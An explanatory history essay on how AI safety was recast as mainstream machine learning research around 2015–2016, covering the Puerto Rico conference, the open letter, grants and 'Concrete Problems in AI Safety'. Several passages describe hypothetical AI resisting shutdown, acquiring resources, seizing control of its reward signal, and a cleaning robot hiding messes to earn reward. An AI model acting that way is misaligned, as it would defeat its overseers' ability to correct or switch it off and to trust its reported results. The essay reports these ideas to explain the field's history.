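# Presenting AI safety as ordinary machine learning engineering to win researcher support

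## Why did machine learning researchers resist talk of AI risk before 2015?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm that their makers did not intend. Most of the people who first wrote about it at length were philosophers, futurists and independent researchers. They worried chiefly that a machine far more capable than humans would escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. Many working AI researchers regarded this argument as science fiction. To win their support, some people who took the worry seriously began, from about 2015, to present safety as ordinary machine learning research on the failures of existing systems, and to say little or nothing about extinction.

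### Basic terms

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program improves by working through examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, which spread through the field after about 2010, does this with neural networks, large webs of simple mathematical functions. Andrew Ng, who had led Google's deep learning team and was by then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that such systems were very good at one thing, learning to map an input to an output. For example, a system can take a photograph and produce a caption.

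Somebody has to define a measure of how good a system's outputs are. In the interview *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), Amodei, a researcher who had worked at Baidu and Google, called this measure the objective function. It might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong or the share of games a program wins at the board game Go.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number, and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers in future. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes the example that most impressed researchers at the time. In 2013 the British company DeepMind published results from a program that played seven Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier algorithms at six of the games and reached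 a superhuman level at three. In a boxing game, it learned on its own to pin its opponent down and punch until the opponent gave way.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Neither existed in 2014, and the argument over AI risk was about whether anyone should be working on them yet.

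### The warnings from outside the field

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine clever enough to design machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until human intelligence was left far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's idea. They wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a small Silicon Valley organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose main founder was Yudkowsky.

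In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used economic theory to predict how advanced AI systems would behave. A utility function, U, gives every possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. A rational agent picks the action, a, with the highest expected utility, which is the sum over all outcomes, o, of each outcome's probability given that action times its utility, or P(o | a) × U(o). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to model themselves, improve themselves and turn their goals into utility functions of this kind. He called these tendencies drives because they would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", which meant that a system with a harmless goal could still cause harm.

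The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest version of the argument for AI risk in his best-seller *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* and identified the two theses behind its central argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still share many intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Together, these imply that a superintelligent machine with a carelessly chosen goal would resist being switched off and would take what it needed, without any malice towards people. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague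 Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" might entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

This argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, so it applies widely but gave an engineer in 2014 little to work with. Bostrom treated the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio of "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, to "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Putting numbers into that ratio required an agreed account of what intelligence is and how far it can grow, and as Brundage pointed out, the field had none. Brundage admired Bostrom's book and thought it had demolished the view that people could safely ignore the subject. But he found that none of its better proposals for controlling a superintelligence were detailed enough to implement soon, and that its chapters on society offered few concrete suggestions.

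### The researchers' objections

AI researchers had already examined the question in 2008, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading professional body, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Ng among the participants, along with Oren Etzioni, who later ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. One group of panelists wanted scientists to explain to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The same group also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying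 the behaviour of complex systems to reduce unexpected outcomes. In effect, they would support something very like safety research as long as nobody tied it to the singularity, the popular name for the point when machine intelligence rapidly outgrows human intelligence.

Researchers most often objected that the risk was too distant. Etzioni, in remarks that the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reproduced, noted that current programs could not pass a fourth-grade science test. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that AI was "eons away". In the best-known version of the objection, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reprints the interview. Robohub (2015) linked to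 it on 27 February 2015, so the remark became public a few weeks after the Puerto Rico conference and open letter that began to change the debate. A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that Ng, who had already sat on AAAI's committee on the subject, repeated the comparison on stage and added that he did not object to committees studying the risk, "but I don't want to be on it".

The Mars comparison combines two claims. The first is that evil AI is far off, by Ng's estimate hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. His colleagues did not obviously agree. In a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom ran, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, though Khatchadourian calls such surveys unscientific. One confident forecast of slow progress also failed quickly. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years of basic research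 before they could describe the content of an image, and Google announced a captioning system a month later. Brundage adds that a long wait would not settle the matter, because the control problem may take decades to solve.

Ng's other claim was harder to answer. He told his interviewer that he didn't "know how to productively work on" evil AI because it was so remote. Michael Jordan of Berkeley, one of the most respected figures in machine learning, made a similar complaint to Gomes (2014), in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. Jordan said that talk of the singularity was partly philosophy and partly literature, and that he never saw it yield an algorithmic idea. Etzioni granted that the sceptics might be wrong and asked for evidence. But the warnings concerned a machine that nobody had built, so there was no experiment to run and no benchmark to improve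 on. Even a researcher who found Bostrom entirely persuasive would still have had trouble deciding what to work on.

Some researchers resisted because they pictured a different danger from the one Bostrom described. Etzioni wrote that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", and compared it to fearing that a calculator would start making its own calculations. Ng stressed that clever software was not becoming sentient. These points don't bear closely on Bostrom's argument, which requires only a system that pursues the goal people gave it, as DeepMind's Atari player already did without any inner life. They do fit the films and headlines through which most people, including researchers, first encountered the subject. Ng told Garling that the hype about "evil killer robots" was "an unnecessary distraction" from the effect of automation on jobs. In The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption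 With the Man Who Built Google's Brain* (2017), he was still setting aside "Terminator" to focus on jobs.

The films also made the topic bad for a researcher's career. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that cranks had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics did not want to be mistaken for them. This explanation suits Bostrom because it doesn't blame his arguments, but others reported the same attitude. *Thoughts regarding Michael Jordan* (2014), a post by a blogger friendly to philosophical questions about AI, describes repeatedly meeting people in the field who thought believers in the singularity were "just crackpots".

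### The memory of the AI winters

AI researchers had also learned to distrust large claims because earlier forecasts in their field had failed. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, collected some of these forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, with a range of 1972 to 1989. When results fell short, the field lost funding and prestige in slumps known as AI winters. Researchers responded by dividing the problem into parts such as vision and speech, and in Khatchadourian's account this made questions about the consequences of success seem "distant, even silly". Horvitz and Selman wrote in 2009 that AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. As late as October 2014, Jordan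 predicted another winter, this time for "big data", within two to five years.

The founders of the AI company Anthropic, several of whom were starting out in the field in those years, remember something close to a taboo. In a filmed conversation that Anthropic released, one of them recalls that in 2014 "there were just some things you couldn't say". Another, who came from physics, had the impression that the AI winter had left researchers "psychologically damaged" and that ambitious ideas were off limits. On this account, researchers didn't discuss the dangers of very powerful AI because they were reluctant to discuss whether it might work, and people have to believe it might work before they can worry about it.

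These memories come from interested parties. Anthropic's founders built a company on the bet that the cautious consensus was wrong, and they look better if everyone else was too timid to speak. Records from the time support the claim that researchers were cautious better than the claim that the subject was taboo. Yann LeCun, who had just become head of Facebook's AI laboratory, told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time", and he kept his reputation. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, openly supported Bostrom. A commenter under V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016) distinguished Ng, who thought human-level AI absurdly far off, from LeCun and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who also thought it distant but approved of people considering the long term. Senior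 researchers could say that AGI would come, but it was much less comfortable to say that it might be catastrophic and that colleagues should act on this now.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the AAAI panel, Selman recalled that the earlier warnings "came from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist. By the middle of the decade, he said, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. They still did not agree on what to do. To involve the research community, Selman suggested work on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour, rather than restrictions on the technology, which he thought would be hard to enforce. He recommended the work on safeguards as a source of interesting research.

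### The engineering framing and strategic reticence

Selman's suggestion is an early example of the engineering framing, which presents AI safety as ordinary machine learning research on concrete failures of current systems. This framing consists of four choices.

- **Problems.** Researchers study failures that they can reproduce today. Amodei's example in the interview with Conn was a speech recogniser that learns from unaccented American speakers in quiet rooms and then performs terribly on accents or background noise.
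- **Words.** "Objective function" and "robustness" take the place of "drives", "singularity" and "superintelligence".
- **Authors.** The names on the work belong to people with a record in machine learning. Amodei himself remarked that Bostrom and Yudkowsky "come from outside the ML field".
- **Venues.** The work goes to the places where machine learning researchers read one another. The earlier dispute had run largely on blogs and in the popular press.

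Someone can make all four choices without trying to persuade anybody. Strategic reticence, by contrast, depends on motive. It means leaving superintelligence or extinction unmentioned because mentioning it would lose support, and it can occur without the engineering framing. Khatchadourian watched Bostrom address AI researchers at the Royal Society in London in 2015. Bostrom assured them that he was no Luddite and urged them to think about the ethical design of AI, but he avoided talk of existential risk, the subject on which he had built his career. He was thinking at the time about how to frame his message, and he knew how academics felt about cranks, so strategic reticence is the natural explanation, though this is an inference.

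Amodei gave a different, methodological reason for keeping to existing systems. In August 2016, shortly after he and his colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", he said he had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. But he argued that researchers who wanted to understand how machine learning goes wrong should, for now, study the kinds of system people had already built, and that doing so would leave them better equipped if the futuristic scenarios arrived. Many other researchers who studied brittle classifiers had no fear of extinction to conceal. To show strategic reticence, a critic needs evidence that the author held that fear, left it out, and did so because of the audience, but the published paper usually shows only that it was left out.

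## What did the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and open letter do?

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought leading AI researchers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with the people who worried most about superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had founded the institute the year before with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, and several others. The meeting led to an open letter that thousands of people signed, a long list of research topics, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

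### A meeting without journalists

SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a study guide to Tegmark's 2017 book, quotes him as saying that the goal was to shift the conversation "from worrying to working". He wanted people to stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on research projects they could start right away. Tegmark gave a more personal account to Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. He had often complained that people didn't take AI safety seriously and that it needed to be more mainstream. Then he made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix, so he had to put some work into "mainstreaming it". He dates the resolution to 1 January 2015, the day before his guests arrived, which can't be right if it led to the conference. But the two accounts are consistent with each other, and neither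 suggests that he expected the guests to settle how dangerous AI was.

The organisers arranged the conference so that scientists could attend without embarrassment. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), they admitted no media and applied the Chatham House rule, under which nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. They called the event "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Most of the eleven members of the scientific committee were respected AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel, were also members. Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended the conference but were not on the committee.

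About 80 people attended, according to the institute's 2015 newsletter (Conn, 2015). One of the five three-hour sessions was about superintelligence. After a morning of overview talks, the guests spent Saturday afternoon on jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and others discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive. The programme left any question about whether machines would have goals until the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to pay for the conference, gave the talks, and Yudkowsky joined the panel. The last morning covered law and ethics. The organisers thus included the frightening subject as one of several, after people had spent a day and a half together, some of it on the beach.

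### What the letter says and leaves out

The institute published the four-paragraph letter on 11 January, and its text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The first paragraph defines intelligence as, roughly, the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, and lists recent successes such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. The second describes the potential benefits of AI, which could include an end to disease and poverty. In the third, the signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the fourth, they say that people can pursue concrete research directions today.

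People with opposed views could each read that explanation as addressing their own concern. Etzioni, who rejected the dystopian vision, could read it as a call for reliable software, which he had long favoured. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had written that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was some credible means of making them safe. For Bostrom, getting a machine to do what people want is the entire control problem, and it becomes harder as the machine becomes more intelligent. The phrase "increasingly capable" sets no upper limit, so the recommendation covers both a better speech recogniser and a superintelligence. The letter also leaves "we" undefined, which avoids an argument about whose wishes an AI should follow.

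The letter does not mention superintelligence, human-level AI or extinction, and it does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". Its only word for harm is "pitfalls", while some form of "benefit" appears six times outside the title. The signatories propose no limit on what anyone may build, and they promise nothing. They refer to the distant future only once, when they cite the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner. The closing line about concrete directions addresses Ng's and Jordan's complaint that there was nothing to work on.

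### Where superintelligence appears in the attached document

The concrete directions are in a longer document attached to the letter, with almost the same title. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, wrote the first draft. In the version of 23 January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) begins with short-term topics: jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and computer science for robust AI. It divides the computer science under four headings and uses the same four for the long term.

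| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that the core of an operating system will not crash | Proving that a system stays safe after it has repeatedly modified itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | A robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again | A very capable system that seizes control of its own reward signal |
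| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Software flaws that let hackers in | A "container" for an AI system that might itself be the attacker |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing control from a self-driving car back to its driver | A system that avoids being switched off because it could not then finish its task |

The validity row is the clearest example. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a perfect proof can still do harm if the real world doesn't satisfy φ or if ψ is the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner has a bad ψ. Its makers wanted a clean floor but asked it to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it does best by dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again. Nobody can prove that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition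 of "desirable" to check it against. An engineer who accepts this about a vacuum cleaner has accepted most of Bostrom's reasoning about a carelessly chosen goal. The remaining dispute is whether a machine will ever be capable enough for the mistake to matter.

The document therefore makes much of the case for worrying about superintelligence, but under other names. Under "control", Russell and colleagues write that a system pursuing almost any task has reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". The document cites him and Bostrom for them but calls them "natural subgoals", which a reader could take for a problem in the design of planning software.

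Superintelligent machines and the "intelligence explosion" appear in the last passage of the last long-term topic, on page eight, immediately before the conclusion. The document cautiously notes that past and current projects have highlighted research on these possibilities as potentially valuable. It then quotes two other sources. The first is the AAAI panel's account of its own scepticism. The second is Stanford's One-Hundred Year Study of Artificial Intelligence, which had listed "Loss of Control of AI systems" as a subject, and the quotation raises the possibility of superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". That phrase, the most alarming in the document, comes from a paper by Horvitz, a former president of AAAI. The passage ends by suggesting that researchers might extend or criticise the work of Yudkowsky's institute.

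Russell and colleagues also justify long-term research by comparing it to home insurance. Roughly, insurance is worth buying when the probability of a loss multiplied by its size is greater than the price. They argue that the probability is not negligible, because confident scientists have been wrong before. Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. They add that the price is modest, but they never estimate the size of the loss. For Bostrom, the loss could be human extinction, which is the main reason to care even if the probability is small. Leaving extinction out removed the strongest part of the argument, but it also meant that readers didn't have to decide whether they believed that part.

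Some people still objected to the agenda. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) kept the passage on superintelligence in the version for AAAI's magazine, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and added a protest to the conclusion. They wrote that critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", and replied, "we vigorously contest this characterization".

The letter comes close to strategic reticence. Tegmark did fear the outcome that it omits, and SuperSummary describes him becoming emotional in a London museum at the thought of machines completely replacing humans. He also wanted to make the subject mainstream. But the fear did appear in the attached document, though late and mostly in other people's words. The institute's purpose was no secret either. University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015),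 a news item from three days after the letter's publication, reported that the institute sought to lessen existential risks and was concentrating on human-level AI. A joint letter can also only contain what its signatories agree on. Etzioni and Yudkowsky disagreed about superintelligence, so a letter both could sign had to leave it out, whatever anyone's motive. The institute has since dropped this reticence, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

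### Who signed

The first signatories came from both sides. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which had supported the conference, reported over 70 signatories on 11 January. They included Russell, Horvitz, the founders of DeepMind and several Google staff, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Conn wrote that "essentially everyone had signed" by the end of the conference.

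The names that followed mattered more for the letter's standing among machine learning researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, all signed, and so did Etzioni. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter, the editor's note to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gave the total as nearly 7,000, including many of the association's fellows. The text of the institute's page gives over 8,000, and a counter on the same page shows 11,251. These totals include everyone who signed, and most of them may not have been AI researchers. The institute's list of prominent signatories doesn't include Ng or Jordan, though either might be in the full list.

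It is hard to tell from the signatures what the signers believed, because signing only required agreeing that the research was worthwhile. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety before the conference, and presents the signatures as showing that this had changed. But a researcher could sign and then give safety no further thought, and Etzioni could sign without retracting anything he had written against the fear of AI. The letter did show that a prominent researcher could publicly put their name next to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, despite the subject's reputation for attracting cranks.

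### What the newspapers made of it

The organisers' side kept to the careful wording in public. The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is a single sentence about making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The same week, CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge, published a longer explanation that starts with automation, self-driving cars and the role of algorithms in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Human-level AI appears near the end, with a reassurance that it is "decades away, or possibly even centuries".

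Journalists described the letter differently. Statt (2015) opened the CNET report *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". Statt wrote that the experts had pledged to coordinate progress in the field so that it would not grow beyond human control, but the letter contains no such pledge. The Verge's story, *Elon Musk and scientists agree*, listed Hawking and Musk first among the signatories and mentioned that Musk had spoken of a Terminator-style future. Its subheading quoted a warning about "meaningful control", a phrase that does not appear in the letter, although the attached document discusses "meaningful human control" of vehicles and weapons.

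This was partly the organisers' doing. They had worded the letter carefully, but they had also collected signatures from Hawking and Musk, whom the public already associated with fear of AI. Those two names probably brought the letter much more coverage, but they also made it inevitable that the coverage would be about doom. A researcher who read only the headlines would have seen the picture of AI safety that the organisers had tried to avoid.

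### The money

Musk announced his donation at the end of the conference, before the letter was public. In Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he cites the agreement among experts as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He is paraphrasing loosely, since the letter never uses the word "safety". Musk already feared AI before the conference, so the signatures can't have caused his worry, but they may well have persuaded him that there were respectable scientists to fund.

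The institute then invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of the $10 million, for projects of up to three years. Nearly 300 applied. On 1 July 2015 it announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million. Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, had a project on how a system should act when it encounters something its designers never anticipated. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on AI systems that explain their decisions. Three teams planned to have AI systems learn what people want by observing their behaviour.

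Applicants could win grants without using the letter's vocabulary. Benja Fallenstein of Yudkowsky's institute received a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Seth Baum, a risk analyst, proposed to model how people might build artificial superintelligence, and named "existential catastrophe" as a possible result. The largest grant, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the total, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre. Tegmark still distanced himself from the films in public. The announcement came out in the week of a new Terminator film, and he told the press that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it distracted from the real issues.

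Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000, about a sixth of the money. Its staff had decided in March 2015 to prioritize risks from AI, with catastrophic accidents in mind. They made the grant partly because the good proposals would cost more than Musk's $6 million. Musk had also required the institute to spend his money evenly over three years, which made it difficult to support shorter projects. The staff also wanted to build a field, and they considered this the first call for proposals aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. They wanted applicants to feel that applying had been worth their time, and they worried that talented people would lose interest in the subject if the institute turned them down. They did not expect to know with confidence whether the projects were succeeding.

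Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the research might turn out to be useless and that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere. It also noted that the institute had an interest in making the applications look good, and that there were significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's information had implied. The people involved also knew each other well. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a fuller version of the same account from the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, discloses that Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of one of the staff who decided on the grant. The head of Yudkowsky's institute, which submitted two proposals, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Mainstream academics did win grants, but people who already took the larger fear seriously did much of the organising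 and funding.

The competition was least successful with researchers at the forefront of machine learning. The institute had told finalists by email that a request for $100,000 was much more likely to succeed than one for $250,000, which was more likely to succeed than one for $500,000. It also capped university overhead charges at 15 per cent. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought budget pressure might partly explain why deep learning, the area where progress was fastest, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

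## Why did the authors of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" avoid superintelligence?

Deep learning researchers were under-represented among the winners of the 2015 grants, but the next attempt to make AI safety respectable came from inside a leading deep learning laboratory. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems on "accidents" in machine learning systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that Musk and others had recently founded. Christiano held one of the 2015 grants.

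"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligence mainly to set it aside. The introduction says that much of the public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, and cites Bostrom's book. It then says that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them can lead to needless speculation that lacks precision. Near the end, a survey of related work discusses Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes under the heading "Futurist Community" and notes that neither had focused much on modern machine learning. A reader could learn that some people worried about superintelligence and where to read about it, but not what the worry was or why anyone held it.

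### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and his co-authors define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine learning system. The definition excludes deliberate misuse but doesn't limit how much harm an accident can do or how capable the system can be, so it covers both a broken vase and the end of the world. The paper illustrates its five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

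- **Negative side effects.** The robot earns reward for moving a box across the room and knocks over a vase on the way. The reward function covers only the box, so breaking the vase costs nothing.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns reward when it sees no messes, so it covers them up.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a lost phone, but it can't ask someone about every object it finds.
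- **Safe exploration.** The robot has to try out new ways of mopping in order to learn, and one of them is to put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned to clean in an office and now works on a factory floor, where the same habits may be dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. Scalable oversight deals with an objective that the designer could judge correctly but can't practically check often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, because the system is still learning or has learned from unsuitable data.

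Amodei and colleagues suggest solutions and experiments for each problem, and their treatment of side effects is typical. A designer could subtract points for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot might damage. They therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀, but a robot with this penalty would resist every change, including those made by other people. A better version compares the future that follows from the robot's actions with the future that would follow under a hypothetical policy of doing nothing, π_null. But a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The measure of distance also matters. Depending on how the system represents the room, a spinning fan could count as constant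 or as constantly changing. As a first experiment, they propose a toy world full of vases, arranged differently each time, to see whether an agent can learn to avoid them without instructions.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, had already discussed a version of this problem informally under the name "low impact agents". Amodei and colleagues cite him but call the penalty an "impact regularizer". A regularizer is an extra term that researchers routinely add to an objective function to discourage unwanted solutions, so they could tell from the new name what kind of mathematics to try.

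### The reasons they gave

The reason they gave most prominently was that earlier discussion of AI safety was vague. Olah's (2016) announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most of that discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". To support the charge of imprecision, the paper cites two critical responses to Bostrom's book. In one of them, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected that Bostrom gives no date or probability for the arrival of superintelligence and writes differential equations for intelligence as if it were a single well-defined quantity.

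But Davis mainly argued that Bostrom was wrong. He denied that great intelligence would bring almost unlimited power, and he thought that getting a machine to understand human ethics was among the easier problems in AI. Once a machine understood human morality, he saw no technical difficulty in making it comply. Amodei and colleagues adopted only the complaint about precision. They were closer to Bostrom on the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal, since they argued that wrong objective functions have general causes and don't simply reflect incompetent designers. They could therefore agree with the sceptics about how to discuss the subject without agreeing that there was little to fear.

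A second consideration was that researchers can test ideas about existing systems. Amodei told Conn in August 2016 that his difference with people who worried about long-term risk was "more tactical". He explained this as a matter of research method, though the word suggests persuasion. He wanted to suspect a problem, test a real system for it, find that the system had one part of the problem and not another, and try again. In July 2017 he told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he distrusted any work without this kind of feedback because people so easily fool themselves. Nobody could do research on AGI directly, he said, because nobody could build one. The standard technique was to find a "short term bridge", a conceptually similar present problem that researchers can study by experiment.

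Another reason he avoided the word "superintelligence" was that he was less sure than Bostrom that it would happen. He preferred "AGI" because he expected AGI to arrive eventually, but thought nobody knew whether a machine would then "rocket past human level".

The "explicit strategy" that Amodei described to Wiblin was also about research. He wanted "a thread running from long-term to short-term things", whereas people talked as if short-term and long-term safety were separate topics competing for attention. The thread would consist of problems that exist in weak systems and would still exist in powerful ones. Researchers would solve each problem in today's systems and update their techniques as the systems improved. He compared this to reinforcement learning, which covers everything from crossing a simple grid to playing Go.

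Amodei used distributional shift as his example. Google had released a photo-captioning system that learned mostly from pictures of white people, and it labelled a Black person as a gorilla. The neural network gave no warning that it was dealing with something unfamiliar. In the long-term version, an AGI trained in a simulation starts work in the real world and accidentally breaks things. Amodei also sketched a superintelligent version, in which the machine makes a mistake while building its first Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that encloses a star. The idea of connecting short-term and long-term problems was not new in 2016. The paper credits earlier online writings by two of its authors as inspiration, including Steinhardt's 2015 "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems".

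Amodei admitted that powerful systems would "almost certainly" have problems of their own, but he was much less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. He thought it better to start with problems people could already identify.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also argued that the research was worth doing whatever readers thought about AGI. Amodei and colleagues expected it to be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks", both short-term and long-term. Machine learning would soon control industrial and medical systems, where even small accidents could hurt people and damage public trust in the technology. Amodei told Wiblin that the research might turn out to be "mostly just ML work", with no relevance to the final systems, and that he would be "pretty happy" with that result. A sceptic could accept this reasoning more easily than the insurance argument in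 the 2015 research agenda, which required believing that the chance of superintelligence was not negligible.

Olah's announcement weakens this argument because it described the five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". If they were minor in 2016, the case for working on them depended on systems becoming much more capable, which many sceptics doubted would happen soon. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" didn't require readers to believe in superintelligence, but they still had to expect a good deal of progress.

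Only one of the reasons directly concerned the audience, and Amodei gave it in the 2017 interview, a year after the paper. He felt that machine learning researchers were confused, because they largely thought AI safety was about machines that would "malevolently rise up and attack their creators". Those who knew better worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. He called this "a silly state of affairs". He said researchers could do work that ultimately pointed towards AGI, but "shouldn't go around with every other word we say being AGI". Christiano and Greg Brockman addressed a milder doubt in OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). They noted that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet, which was roughly Ng's complaint.

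### How Olah and Amodei built support

In the filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei says the paper began while he was procrastinating on another project, which he has since forgotten. He and Olah decided to write down some open problems in AI safety and ground them in the machine learning of the day. He adds that "Chris knows the story", and the next speaker, almost certainly Olah, describes a much more deliberate effort.

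Olah calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". He says many people at the time did not take safety seriously, so the goal was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, often from the existing literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He remembers spending a long time talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

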